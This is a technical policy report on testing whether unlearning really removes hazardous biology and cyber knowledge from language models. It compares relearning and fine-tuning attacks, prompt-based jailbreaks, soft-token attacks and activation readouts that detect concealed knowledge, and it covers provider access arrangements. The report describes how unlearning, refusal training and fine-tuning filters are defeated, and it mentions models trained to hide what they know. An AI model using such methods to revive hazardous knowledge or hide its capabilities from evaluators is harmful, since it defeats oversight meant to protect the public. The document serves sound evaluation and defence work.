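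| Method | After unlearning | After the attack | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 29.0 | 69.0 | 1.14 |
| Gradient ascent, sharpness-aware | 29.3 | 62.4 | 0.95 |
| NPO | 25.9 | 66.7 | 1.07 |
| RMU | 26.7 | 49.8 | 0.62 |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9 | 58.8 | 0.85 |
| MLP Breaking, sharpness-aware | 21.8 | 48.5 | 0.63 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 22.1 | 29.7 | 0.18 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR, sharpness-aware | 25.9 | 31.4 | 0.14 |
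| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 22.8 | 26.4 | 0.09 |

A share above 1 means the attacked model did better than the original. Training on similar questions can by itself improve a score, so Deeb and Roger gave the original model the same training before comparing the two.

CIR made by far the largest difference. MCU helped when combined with CIR but did little without it. MLP Breaking with MCU alone still rebounded to 57.5. Sharpness-aware training lowered the score after the attack for several methods but raised it slightly for MLP Breaking with CIR. On the cybersecurity questions, however, sharpness-aware training with CIR beat MCU with CIR, scoring 28.5 after the attack compared with 31.6. The developers of a rival method ran these tests.

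The margins on biology are also small. The set had only 144 questions, and a fifth of that is about 29, so the gap between 29.7 and 26.4 is about one question. Xiao and colleagues chose how many components to strip partly by looking at scores after the attack. When they stripped only two, the model scored 36.7 after the attack, worse than without MCU. But MCU also reduced the rebound on two other models of similar size, by 0.3 to 12.3 percentage points.

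The researchers also tried an attack aimed at their own defence, in which the attacker has the original model and trains the unlearned one to reproduce its activations. This is a demanding test, though nobody who had the original would need to do this. The score after this attack was 28.0 with MCU and 31.8 with CIR alone. The researchers did not test MCU against adversarial prompts. Their relearning attacks trained on a small set of short facts, and somebody with a large collection of biology papers could attempt much more extensive relearning.

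Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) conclude in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of work up to mid-2026, that none of the methods they reviewed achieves true forgetting. Their definition of true forgetting is close to the never-seen claim. They also say that the usual benchmarks detect suppression well but cannot certify removal against relearning attacks. They regard true forgetting as the minimum needed to protect against hazardous knowledge. A safety case needs only the relearning claim, but the best results so far come from small question sets and would not establish even that claim for biological weapons.

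### Leaving the material out of the training data

All these methods start from a model that has already learned the material. A developer can instead filter that material out of the data before the original training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues for this approach as a way to build tamper-resistant safeguards into models whose weights anyone can download.

In relearning tests, harmless text revived knowledge in the unlearned models because the knowledge was still there. If filtering has kept hazardous material out of the training data, harmless text has nothing to revive, and an attacker has to find the material and train the model on it from the beginning. The filtered model should then learn about as slowly as a comparison model, because neither has been trained on the material before.

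Filtering also has limits. An attacker with enough hazardous text and computing power can still teach a filtered model the subject. A user who already has a dangerous paper can paste it into the prompt and ask for help with it. Filters also miss some dangerous text, and Łucki and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to discard all the dangerous information in a modern training set. A developer can filter the training data for its next model from the start, but filtering the data for a model already on the market means paying to train it again.

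A provider that relies on filtering can also offer evidence about the process, such as the filter's rules and records of what it removed. A relearning test would still be a useful check on that evidence. If fine-tuning on ten harmless examples sharply raised a supposedly filtered model's hazardous-biology score, the most likely explanation would be that the filter had missed hazardous material.

### What a failed attack shows

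How much unlearned knowledge an attack recovers depends heavily on how much fine-tuning it uses. When Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned on ten harmless examples, NPO looked like the most robust method and RMU the weakest. In the much longer attack by Xiao and colleagues, NPO lost all its protection and RMU kept some. The two teams used different models, training texts and versions of the methods, so the amount of fine-tuning may not fully explain the difference. Even so, a ranking of methods under one attack does not reliably hold under another.

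Whether a defence against fine-tuning holds also depends on how the attacker trains the model. Deeb and Roger used a wide search of settings to overcome RepNoise, a defence that adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful text. Their attack raised the model's score to the level the original model reached after fine-tuning. Another defence, TAR, which trains a model to withstand tampering, stops some fine-tuning attacks, but attackers can get past it by training a small adapter instead of all the weights.

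So a tester who finds no recovery has learned only that this attack failed, and should try others. The form of the text matters as well as the settings. *Deep Ignorance*, for example, includes instructions for having a language model rewrite a scientific document as a lecture or a multiple-choice exam. A tester could use such rewrites to present the same facts in several forms before concluding that the facts had no effect.

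The best score from a wide search will be somewhat too high by luck alone. On 157 four-option questions, a model that only guesses will typically score within three or four percentage points of 25%, and the best of several dozen attempts will often be above that range. This may help explain why a model that had never seen the made-up birthdays reached 31.2% in the check by Deeb and Roger. A tester who searches widely on the unlearned model should therefore search just as widely on the comparison model.

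Testers can also check whether their attack detects hidden knowledge by trying it on a model known to contain some. Deeb and Roger taught a model made-up birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% of the questions correctly. They then froze those layers and ran the unlearning on the second half alone, so the birthdays were certainly still in the weights. To make the hiding more selective, they required the model to keep answering questions about other people's birthdays. After unlearning, the model scored 35% on the forgotten birthdays and 82% on the others. The attack quickly raised the score on the forgotten birthdays to 83%.

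If an attack finds nothing in the copy of a model under examination, that result is considerably stronger evidence that the knowledge was removed when the same attack finds knowledge the tester deliberately hid in another copy. It still does not prove removal, because the developer's method may hide knowledge differently from the tester's.

### Evidence from small models

All the experiments described here used open models with seven to nine billion weights. Researchers need the weights to run these attacks, and they need models small enough to train dozens of times, which rules out the largest commercial models.

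Results from small models may not carry over unchanged to larger ones. A larger model may need fewer examples to recover forgotten knowledge, but it may also learn new material faster, which would make recovery harder to distinguish from new learning. Its developer may also have better unlearning methods than the published ones. The experiments on small models show that common methods can lower the score almost to chance while leaving most of the knowledge in place. They don't establish whether a particular large model has the same weakness, and testing one takes far more computing power.

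Multiple-choice tests are also limited, because a model that picks the right option may still be unable to explain a procedure or correct a mistake in one. When Łucki and colleagues attacked RMU with specially optimised prompts, some prompts restored much of the WMDP-Bio score but left the model unable to hold a sensible conversation. A high score after relearning is good evidence that facts remain in the weights, but measuring how much help the model could give someone requires longer, open-ended tasks.

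## What can be learned by querying a model

Relearning tests require the tester to change the model's weights. If prompts alone were enough to check a claim of removal, the AI Office would have little reason to ask a provider for anything more.

### The lower-bound argument

The argument that prompts are not enough has three steps:

1. A tester can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts.
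2. The most harmful answer the tester finds is therefore a lower bound on the most harmful answer the model could give.
3. So queries can refute a claim that knowledge is gone, but they cannot establish it.

The second step is a matter of logic. Let h(x, θ) stand for how much hazardous knowledge a model with weights θ reveals in reply to the prompt x. The highest value among the prompts a tester tried cannot exceed the highest value among all prompts. The relearning claim adds a third quantity, because an attacker who can fine-tune may also pick new weights θ′ within some training budget:

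highest h(x, θ) over the prompts tried
≤ highest h(x, θ) over all prompts
≤ highest h(x, θ′) over all prompts and all weights within the budget

The last line can't be smaller than the one above it, because the budget always includes the option of not training. A tester who only sends prompts therefore faces two gaps. Better prompts narrow the first, but no amount of prompting can close the second, because even a complete list of the model's present answers wouldn't show how it would answer after further training.

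A tester can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, but a small random sample can still support conclusions about the whole, as in polling. If a tester draws n prompts at random from the questions that ordinary users ask, and none gets a useful answer, the true rate of useful answers is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 3,000 prompts, that is one in a thousand. This is good evidence for the refusal claim but poor evidence for the prompting claim, because an attacker does not pick prompts at random and needs only one that works.

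Attacks also have more in common than the number of possible prompts suggests. Che and colleagues ran five input-space attacks against the same collection of unlearned models and found correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 between the attacks' success rates. A model that resisted one usually resisted the others, so a few well-chosen attacks may indicate how a model would respond to many others. But all five were existing methods, and a new attack may not resemble them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) concludes that sampling cannot efficiently cover the range of inputs, so the result depends on which techniques the evaluator uses.

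The provider can make queries more informative without giving access to the model's internals. A commercial product often wraps the model in filters that block certain prompts and replies, and the model may also have learned to refuse. Charnock and colleagues suggest letting evaluators query a version without refusal training, switch off the filters and read the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before its answer. These measures help evaluators tell whether a model is refusing to answer or is unable to. They do not undo unlearning, which is in the weights and cannot be switched off.

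The third step holds only if the correct answer came from the model, not the tester. A short, plain question easily meets this condition, but some of the most powerful input attacks do not.

### Sixty-five models and eleven attacks

Che and colleagues measured how much less effective input attacks are than tampering. They used eight methods to make Llama 3 8B Instruct unlearn hazardous biology. They saved eight versions from each run as the unlearning grew stronger, and added one version released by other researchers, making 65 models. They attacked every model in eleven ways and scored it on WMDP-Bio.

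The five input-space attacks changed only the prompt. In the simplest, the researchers wrote an introduction by hand, claiming that the questions came from an answer key checked by experts. In another, they used a second language model to propose text to add to the prompt and revise it based on the results. The other three built strings of tokens automatically, and two of those used the model's gradients to choose which token to swap next.

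The six tampering attacks changed the model itself. Two altered its embeddings or activations as it ran. One pruned the model, deleting the 15% of weights that seemed least important. The other three fine-tuned it, either on biology papers (changing all the weights or only a LoRA adapter) or on ordinary encyclopedia text.

The table shows the best version from five of the eight unlearning methods. The original model scored 0.70. The recovered shares are calculated from the published scores.

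| Method | After unlearning | After best input attack | After best tampering attack | Recovered share, input | Recovered share, tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 1.02 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

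Representation rerouting, also called circuit breaking, trains the model so that its activations on the unwanted subject point in directions unrelated to the original ones. A model trained this way would have passed a test based on prompts, because the best input attack raised its score by only 0.02, and the standard error of a score near 0.25 on a test of this size is about 0.012. But tampering restored nine-tenths of what the model had lost. With ELM, which trains the model to write as if it knew nothing about the subject, prompts recovered 30% of the loss and tampering recovered all of it.

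Representation rerouting and ELM also scored highest on the researchers' own measure of unlearning, at 0.96 and 0.95. The measure runs from 0 for the original model to 1 for a model that can only guess at the hazardous biology questions in WMDP-Bio and has lost no other abilities. A developer who used this measure to choose a method would have picked one of these two, and fine-tuning almost completely reversed both.

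TAR was the only method that held up, but it damaged the model's writing so badly that a provider could not sell it. On a test of longer written answers, the original model scored 0.78 and the TAR model 0.12, and the researchers found that the TAR model often struggled to write fluently.

The comparison probably overstates how well prompting would work for an outsider who can only query the model. Although input-space attacks change only the model's input, the two most effective ones used gradients, which such a tester does not have. The tester could build the strings on an open model and hope that they also work on the closed one, or fall back on prompts written by people and other language models.

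Input attacks also took more computation. One gradient-based attack took between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes, each a single run of the model, while fine-tuning took far fewer. Che and colleagues report that their fine-tuning attacks undid the unlearning within 16 training steps, although four of the nine runs in their list of settings took between 25 and 50.

The shortest run matters more than the exact limit. The researchers trained all the weights for a single step on 64 passages of harmless biology, and the score rose by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. They did not use a comparison model, so the longer runs on hazardous papers could in principle have taught the models something new, but one step on harmless text is far too little training to explain a gain of that size.

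All 65 models descend from one small model, and many are successive snapshots of the same unlearning run, so the study provides far fewer than 65 independent trials. It shows that a varied set of prompts can recover almost none of the knowledge a model was meant to unlearn, even when that knowledge remains almost intact.

### What fine-tuning reveals about untried prompts

Fine-tuning might serve as an overload test for a model that the public can only query. Che and colleagues borrow this idea from structural engineers, who test a building against loads several times greater than it should ever carry because they cannot foresee every load. The analogy offers a reply to a provider who might object that a fine-tuning attack is irrelevant to its product because users can only send prompts.

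For this to work, fine-tuning should succeed at least as well as any prompt. In theory it must, because a tester who can fine-tune the model can also leave the weights unchanged and use the best prompt. In practice, the tester tries only a few training runs and may miss the best attack. The researchers therefore compared the better of the LoRA and full fine-tuning attacks on each model with the best of the five input attacks. Fine-tuning did as well or better on 64 of the 65 models.

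They repeated the comparison with an attack that belonged to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Only the co-authors from the institute knew how it worked, so it better represented an attack nobody had prepared for. Fine-tuning matched or beat the institute's attack on 60 of the 65 models.

A high estimate is cautious but can be uninformative. After the best tampering attack, every method except TAR scored between 0.57 and 0.71, even though some had resisted prompts much better than others. An evaluator who looked only at the fine-tuning results would judge representation rerouting and ELM almost the same, and would miss that prompts recovered six times as large a share from ELM as from representation rerouting.

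Gentler tampering distinguished better between models. Pruning, fine-tuning on encyclopedia text and disturbing the embeddings or activations all succeeded more often on models that were also vulnerable to prompts. Results from pruning and fine-tuning on encyclopedia text still correlated with those of the institute's secret attack, though less closely. Results from fine-tuning on biology papers differed from all the others, which fits its use as an upper bound.

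Including tampering attacks improved prediction modestly. The researchers tried to predict the success of the worst input attack on a model from the success of four other attacks. The correlation was 0.77 when they could choose only input attacks as predictors and 0.83 when they could also choose tampering attacks. For the average input attack, tampering gave no consistent improvement. They consider their estimate of the benefit conservative because their input attacks were so alike that each predicted the others unusually well. That is plausible, but nobody can measure how well tampering predicts attacks that do not yet exist.

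Two further results limit the use of fine-tuning as an overload test. Once the researchers controlled for a model's ordinary WMDP-Bio score, the success of tampering on WMDP-Bio was only weakly related to the model's performance on the institute's own biology exam. In a parallel experiment on nine models, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests, a commercial multi-turn conversational attack was generally at least as successful as fine-tuning. A skilled conversation can therefore exceed the ceiling that fine-tuning was supposed to set, at least when the safeguard is refusal.

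An evaluator of a closed model learns something from fine-tuning that more prompting would not provide. When prompts fail to elicit the knowledge that was meant to be unlearned and fine-tuning fails too, the evaluator has a much stronger case that untried prompts will also fail. But if one training step recovers the knowledge, it was still in the model, and the provider is relying on nobody finding a prompt that elicits it.

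### What log-probabilities add

Some APIs also report log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token. A tester who can obtain these for a text of their own choosing can work out how likely the model was to give any particular answer, even one it never wrote:

log P(answer | question) = sum over the answer's tokens of log P(token | question and earlier tokens)

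Log-probabilities greatly reduce the number of samples a tester needs. Suppose a model answers a question correctly once in a thousand attempts. A tester who reads only finished replies must ask about 3,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the correct answer at least once. A tester with log-probabilities can find the probability of that answer with one request. Charnock and colleagues make the general point that direct access to probabilities reduces random variation in results, so an evaluator can reach a firm conclusion from fewer samples. This is especially useful when the provider limits how many requests a tester may send.

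Log-probabilities also make it easier to search for a working prompt, because the tester can see which failed attempts came closer to producing the right answer. If one wording raises the probability of that answer from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the tester can keep adjusting in that direction. One of the attacks used by Che and colleagues worked this way and needed no gradients.

Very low probabilities for true answers can be suspicious, just as a score well below chance is on a multiple-choice test. If an unlearned model consistently assigns true answers much lower probabilities than plausible false ones, a tester should check whether a comparison model does the same, because some true answers are worded less naturally.

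None of this closes the second gap in the lower-bound argument. Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation work by lowering these same probabilities, so successful suppression and true removal can produce the same low values. Log-probabilities describe the model's current behaviour in more detail than its text does, but they do not measure how little training it would take to change that behaviour.

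Providers also have a commercial reason to withhold log-probabilities. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used them to work out details of a model's size and internal design.

### When the tester supplies the answer

A model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. An ordinary prompt can use only the embeddings of the model's fixed vocabulary. A tester who has the weights can also insert soft tokens, which are lists of numbers that correspond to no word or symbol. The tester uses gradients to adjust those numbers until the model writes a chosen text. The weights don't change, so success looks like proof that they already contained the text. Researchers have used soft tokens to extract information that a model had supposedly unlearned.

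In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested that inference using facts about invented authors. They fine-tuned a version of Llama 2 on the facts, used seven methods to make it unlearn them, and counted how many soft tokens were needed to elicit the answers. The average was 2.95 for the fine-tuned model before unlearning, between 3.06 and 3.40 for the unlearned versions, and 3.07 for the original model, which had not been trained on the facts. The differences were not statistically significant.

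Instead of facts, they then asked for random strings of characters, which no model could have memorised. One soft token was enough to produce 150 random characters, and ten produced more than 400.

The information must have come from the tester, who had to know the target text to adjust the soft tokens towards it. Each embedding in these models holds 4,096 numbers, or about 65,000 bits at 16 bits per number, far more than the about 980 bits needed to encode 150 random characters drawn from 94 symbols. Chen and colleagues describe the attack as an extreme form of a known fine-tuning technique that trains a piece of the prompt without changing the weights. An auditor who relied on this attack would accuse every developer, including one whose model had never seen the material.

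The problem comes from fitting a separate set of soft tokens to each answer. Che and colleagues also adjusted embeddings, but they trained one adjustment on 64 questions and applied it to all the others. That adjustment could not contain the answers to the other questions, so any improvement on them had to come from the model. A tester can also run the same attack on a comparison model that never learned the material, which is the control that revealed the problem.

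Ordinary prompts can also supply the answer, though less efficiently. If a tester pastes a paper on a pathogen into the prompt and the model then answers questions about it, the test shows only that the model can use the text it was given. A correct answer refutes a removal claim only when the prompt did not contain the answer and the model is unlikely to have guessed or inferred it.

### Reading activations instead of training

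Fine-tuning a large model is expensive and intrusive, so a test that could detect suppressed knowledge without it would be useful. Two studies from autumn 2026 tested ways to do this.

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, look at how a model's activations change when a question mentions a particular subject. They take a question about, say, Harry Potter and make a copy in which another name replaces his. For each question i they compute

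Δv_i = h(q_i) − average of h(a_i)

where h stands for the activations at one layer of the model, q_i is the original question and a_i are its anonymised copies. The subtraction cancels most of what the two versions share, such as grammar. If the model knows about Harry Potter, the differences should point in similar directions from one question to the next. If the name means nothing to it, they should scatter.

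The measure worked well on models that had not gone through unlearning. In each of ten models with up to 14 billion weights, the differences were more scattered for invented authors than for Harry Potter. The measure also detected suppression that was not visible in the answers. After gradient ascent on one version of Llama 3, the model's answers had no overlap with the correct ones, but the scatter was almost the same as in the original model.

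Scatter was a weaker predictor of whether attacks would succeed. The researchers applied five unlearning methods to three models and three subjects, then tried to recover the knowledge with prompts containing worked examples, an automated search for prompts, and direct changes to the activations. The best measures of scatter correlated with the success of these attacks at about 0.45 to 0.51 in absolute value. The prompts with worked examples recovered almost nothing on average, so there was little success to predict.

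The direction of the relationship also varied by attack. More scatter went with less recovery from worked examples but more recovery from the other two attacks. Peleg and colleagues suggest that a scattered representation gives some attacks more openings, though they did not test this. Until somebody explains the difference, an evaluator cannot treat high scatter as reassuring. The study did not include any fine-tuning attacks. The test also needs access to the model's activations.

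*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) evaluates a readout designed to detect whether a model recognises facts that it will not state. The readout worked against several forms of concealment. In a model trained to hide what it knew, recognition of the hidden material was 0.85, compared with about 0.30 for items the model did not know. In a model protected by circuit breaking, it was 0.90. Prompts had little success against circuit breaking in the experiments by Che and colleagues, so the readout appears to detect something here that prompts miss.

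RMU produced the opposite result, lowering recognition in the nine-billion-weight Gemma 2 model from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for unknown items. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* treats this as erasure, but relearning tests point to suppression. On Zephyr-7B, RMU lowered recognition from 0.91 to 0.46, yet when Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned an RMU version of the same model on ten harmless examples, it recovered most of what it had lost. The readout can therefore detect knowledge that a model conceals but miss knowledge that a few minutes of training would restore. A positive result would be useful evidence against a provider, but a negative one would not clear the provider.

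Research on tamper resistance still uses fine-tuning to measure success. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports that unlearning applied after the main training "can be rapidly undone", and asks whether suppressing a subject during that training works better. Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical text out of the training data for a model with one billion weights and also used gradient ascent against the subject at intervals throughout training. To predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, this model needed more than 20 times as much medical text in fine-tuning as a model trained with filtering alone. Both models have little medical knowledge before fine-tuning, so a tester who could only ask them questions could not measure that difference.

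## Fine-tuning a model without receiving its weights

A relearning test changes a model's weights, but the tester can direct the training without receiving a copy of them. Several workable arrangements give the tester more access than a query-only API but less than a full copy of the model. These arrangements matter because providers guard their weights closely and tend to prefer access they can control.

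### Access levels and the Code of Practice

Charnock and colleagues sort evaluators' access to a model into three levels. Black-box access covers prompts and outputs, and can include special versions of the model, such as copies saved at different points in training. Grey-box access adds partial views of the internals, such as log-probabilities and some activations. It also adds "unfiltered fine-tuning", which is fine-tuning on data the evaluator chooses. White-box access lets the evaluator read and alter activations, see gradients and fine-tune with a custom loss function.

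Their paper's table of access methods lists fine-tuning under grey-box access, but the definition of white-box access in the text also includes it. Control over the loss function, the formula that training tries to minimise, mostly explains the overlap. A grey-box evaluator supplies examples, and the provider's software trains on them in the usual way, by making their text more probable. A white-box evaluator can also change the loss function. Most published relearning attacks used ordinary training, so grey-box access would have been enough for them. One exception is Xiao and colleagues' attack, which needs its own loss function because it trains an unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations.

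These levels are relevant to EU policy through the 2025 Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Providers that sign it should give external evaluators "appropriate" access, for which the Code recognises three standards. Charnock and colleagues match each standard to one of these levels.

| Model access | Standard in the Code | When it might be suitable |
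|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Best practice | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
| Grey-box | The state of the art | A significant jump in capability |
| White-box | More innovative methods | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

They present the mapping as their reading of a text that leaves room for disagreement. Their evidence for the middle row shows that companies have let outsiders fine-tune models on custom data, but not that this fine-tuning was unfiltered. The Code also concerns evaluators that a provider brings in, whereas the AI Office's own evaluations are based on Article 92. But if the mapping is right, a provider could give the minimum access the Code requires without letting an evaluator test a relearning claim.

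### Who controls the training run

The table compares four ways to run the test. A commercial fine-tuning service lets customers adapt a model to their own work. An unrestricted training interface would let the tester train the model on the provider's machines without the commercial service's limits. A tester on the provider's premises would work inside the company's own systems. A secure enclave is protected hardware that can run the test without either side seeing the other's secrets. The last three columns show what each arrangement can offer if both sides set it up well.

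| | Commercial service | Unrestricted training interface | Provider's premises | Secure enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Tester supplies it, provider may screen it or add to it | Tester | Tester | Tester |
| Steps and learning rate | Tester, within the provider's limits | Tester | Tester | Tester, in code that both sides approve |
| Choice of weights trained | Provider | Tester, among the options the interface supports | Tester | Tester, if the provider reveals enough of the model's structure |
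| Checkpoints | Provider decides which to keep | Tester can save and score one after any step | Tester, on the provider's machines | Tester can score them, but they vanish when the enclave shuts down |
| Who can see the test | Provider can see the training text and the exam | Provider can see both | Provider may be able to see both | Provider can see the approved code, but not the private data |

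### How a commercial service can mislead a tester

A company that sells fine-tuning has good reason to stop its customers from making a harmful model. An evaluator running a relearning test is trying to make one, so a commercial service's safeguards can interfere with the test at every stage.

The service may reject the training text. Microsoft automatically checks training data on Azure, its cloud platform, and a job fails if the check finds harmful content above a set severity. Such checks can also make mistakes. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a customer complains that the company rejected a harmless file as unsafe without explaining why. Nobody has verified the complaint, but a filter for dangerous biology could plausibly reject ordinary microbiology too. A rejected file leaves the tester with no result, which is different from finding no recovery.

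A provider could also mix its own safety examples into the tester's data. If it added nine examples for each one the tester supplied, a run that appeared to train on biology data for 50 steps would contain only about five steps' worth of that data. A tester who did not know this would greatly overestimate how hard the model was to retrain.

The available settings may be too narrow to defeat a defence like RepNoise, which Deeb and Roger overcame with a wide search. The service described in OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide lets customers set the number of epochs, the batch size and a learning-rate multiplier, which scales a rate that OpenAI chooses. The guide lists no setting for choosing which weights to train. Microsoft says that its service uses LoRA, which trains only a small adapter.

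OpenAI also keeps checkpoints only from the last three epochs of a job. In a run of ten epochs, the tester would lose the checkpoints from the first seven and could miss the peak in recovery, which sometimes comes early and then fades. The tester could get the earlier checkpoints by running several shorter jobs at extra cost, but these would not show what happened within an epoch.

The checks after training may be the most misleading. OpenAI assesses each fine-tuned model in 13 categories of harm and blocks its deployment if too many answers fail in any of them. If a tester runs 20 attacks, four of them revive hazardous knowledge, and the service blocks those four models, the tester can question only the other 16 and will see no recovery, even though four attacks worked. The strength of this effect in practice is uncertain, because none of the 13 categories is specific to biological weapons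 and a model could regain a great deal of virology and still pass.

A successful attack through a commercial service is still strong evidence against the relearning claim. OpenAI's service accepts files with as few as ten examples, the number Łucki and colleagues used to restore most of what one unlearned model had lost. Che and colleagues cite earlier research in which fine-tuning on ten examples overcame the safeguards of GPT-3.5, a closed OpenAI model.

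If an attack through a provider's fine-tuning service fails, that is evidence that the service's customers would also fail, because they face the same checks and limits. It is much weaker evidence about a thief who has the weights and can fine-tune them without those restrictions. A provider that gave the AI Office only its ordinary fine-tuning service would therefore leave the theft scenario untested, and the service's screening might conflict with the provider's legal duty not to impede an evaluation.

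### Which services exist in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages, according to its *Deprecations* page. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July it also stopped accepting them from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models.

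The guide lists only three models for this kind of fine-tuning, all from the GPT-4.1 family and dated April 2025. OpenAI scheduled the smallest for shutdown on 23 October 2026. By then it was publishing instructions for moving to GPT-6. An evaluator who signed up as a new customer therefore could not start a training job, and an established customer could not use the listed service to test OpenAI's newest models.

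In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues gave GPT-4o on Azure as an example of a model that users could fine-tune through an API. Microsoft checks the training data and tests the finished model for harmful responses before a customer can deploy it. Such terms differ between companies and can change within months, so an evaluator cannot assume that a suitable service will exist for the model under examination.

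A provider that closes its customer fine-tuning service also removes one reason to give evaluators fine-tuning access. Charnock and colleagues report that the AI Evaluator Forum recommends such access when a model's users can fine-tune it. Removing that reason makes sense if customers are the only concern, since they can no longer attempt relearning, but closing the service doesn't change the risk from stolen weights.

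A provider that closes its public fine-tuning service can still fine-tune models, because it needs that ability to develop its own. It could give an evaluator an account on an internal system without reopening the service to the public.

### What a training API can do

Some companies already sell much more detailed control over training, though for models whose weights are public. The AI company Thinking Machines released one such service, Tinker, in autumn 2025. The largest model that InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives as an example is a version of Qwen, a Chinese open model, with 235 billion weights.

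The customer writes a short program that runs on an ordinary computer and sends instructions to Thinking Machines' servers. The service's documentation, Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, describes a few basic operations, which a tester could combine as follows:

1. Send a batch of text and a loss function. The servers run the model on the text and compute the gradients.
2. Ask for an update. The servers adjust the weights, using a standard method called Adam, according to Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient* page.
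3. Put exam questions to the altered model and score its answers.
4. Save the model's state, then repeat with another batch.

The tester decides what happens at every step. A program could try a low learning rate, score the model after each update, stop when the score starts to fall and begin again at a higher rate. A careful relearning test needs this kind of search, and the tester can run it without having the weights on their own computer.

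Thinking Machines also lets customers write their own loss functions, which Charnock and colleagues classify as white-box access. A training API can therefore offer one of the deepest kinds of access in their scheme while the weights stay on someone else's servers. Baseten, which hosts AI models, also documents a training API with the same basic operations.

Model size does not seem to be an obstacle either. The published relearning tests used models with seven to nine billion weights, and Tinker supports models with one billion to more than a trillion.

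But Tinker fine-tunes only with LoRA. Thinking Machines believes that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning for many important uses, though in those uses the customer wants the model to learn. Some defences, such as TAR, resist one method better than the other, so an evaluator should be able to use both. An evaluator limited to LoRA would miss any knowledge that only full fine-tuning could revive.

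Tinker's customers can also download the weights they have trained, which reveals little when the original model is already public. A provider of a closed model would leave out the download function, and the relearning test does not need it.

Charnock and colleagues use the term structured access for interfaces that give outsiders deeper access to a model while protecting it against misuse. Such an interface can still leak information, because gradients, activations and log-probabilities may help an outsider reconstruct parts of the model. However, a relearning test needs the gradients only to update the model, so the provider does not have to send them to the tester. The provider can also limit log-probabilities to the exam's answer options. Charnock and colleagues think that companies could already provide the level of access the paper calls grey-box, and that existing technical and legal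 safeguards can probably deal with the remaining security risks.

### Working on the provider's premises

An evaluator could instead go to the provider and use the provider's training systems. This can give the evaluator as much control as holding the weights, because the tools engineers use to develop the model can also fine-tune it, prune it or alter its activations. It also avoids building a new interface for a single evaluation.

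Charnock and colleagues describe safeguards that other industries use for visiting inspectors. A company can screen and escort the inspectors, record what they do, keep their devices off its wireless network, and give them temporary accounts limited to the systems they need. These safeguards take staff time, and a company may have few employees who know how to set them up.

Accounts differ on how common such deep access is. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no external evaluator had yet piloted white-box access to a closed model. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, say that many evaluators receive direct access to weights for some high-stakes tests, but that these tend to be people with close ties to the developer, such as those working as its employees. The accounts may differ only in whom they count as external.

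The main weakness of this arrangement is that the provider owns the computers, so its staff may be able to see the training text and the evaluator's test questions. They could then train the next model to do badly on those questions without removing the wider knowledge. This could also happen by accident if the questions ended up in later training data.

### Secure enclaves

An enclave is meant to protect both the provider's model and the evaluator's questions. Trask, Messing and colleagues describe a processor whose manufacturer has given it secret numbers that nobody else can read. When the enclave starts, the processor creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory. The company that runs the data centre can inspect the memory but sees only encrypted data.

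The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software running in the enclave. Most of that software is open source, so both parties can build their own copy and check that its fingerprint matches. The provider sends in the weights, and the evaluator sends in the questions, only after the fingerprints match. Code runs only if both have approved it. The evaluator receives overall scores, and the enclave then shuts down.

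The code may itself contain trade secrets about how the provider's model works, so the provider might not want to show it to an evaluator. But an evaluator who cannot read the code has to worry that it will copy the evaluator's questions and send them out. Trask, Messing and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code, while the enclave's software checks that the hidden parts use only approved operations. These include multiplying two tables of numbers but not sending data over a network.

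The protection depends on the chip's secrets not leaking, the software having no serious flaw, and the data-centre operator and chip manufacturer not working together to break it. In the 2026 pilots, Google owned both the model and the cloud service that hosted the enclave. The design is supposed to withstand this because Google cannot read the enclave's memory by itself. A regulator might prefer a separate host, because more companies would then have to collude to break the protection.

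OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran the first trial in 2024 with staff of Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the participants used GPT-2, a small public model, and five rows from a public biology dataset. The trial therefore tested the procedure without any real secrets to protect. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which 1 minute and 11 seconds was machine time.

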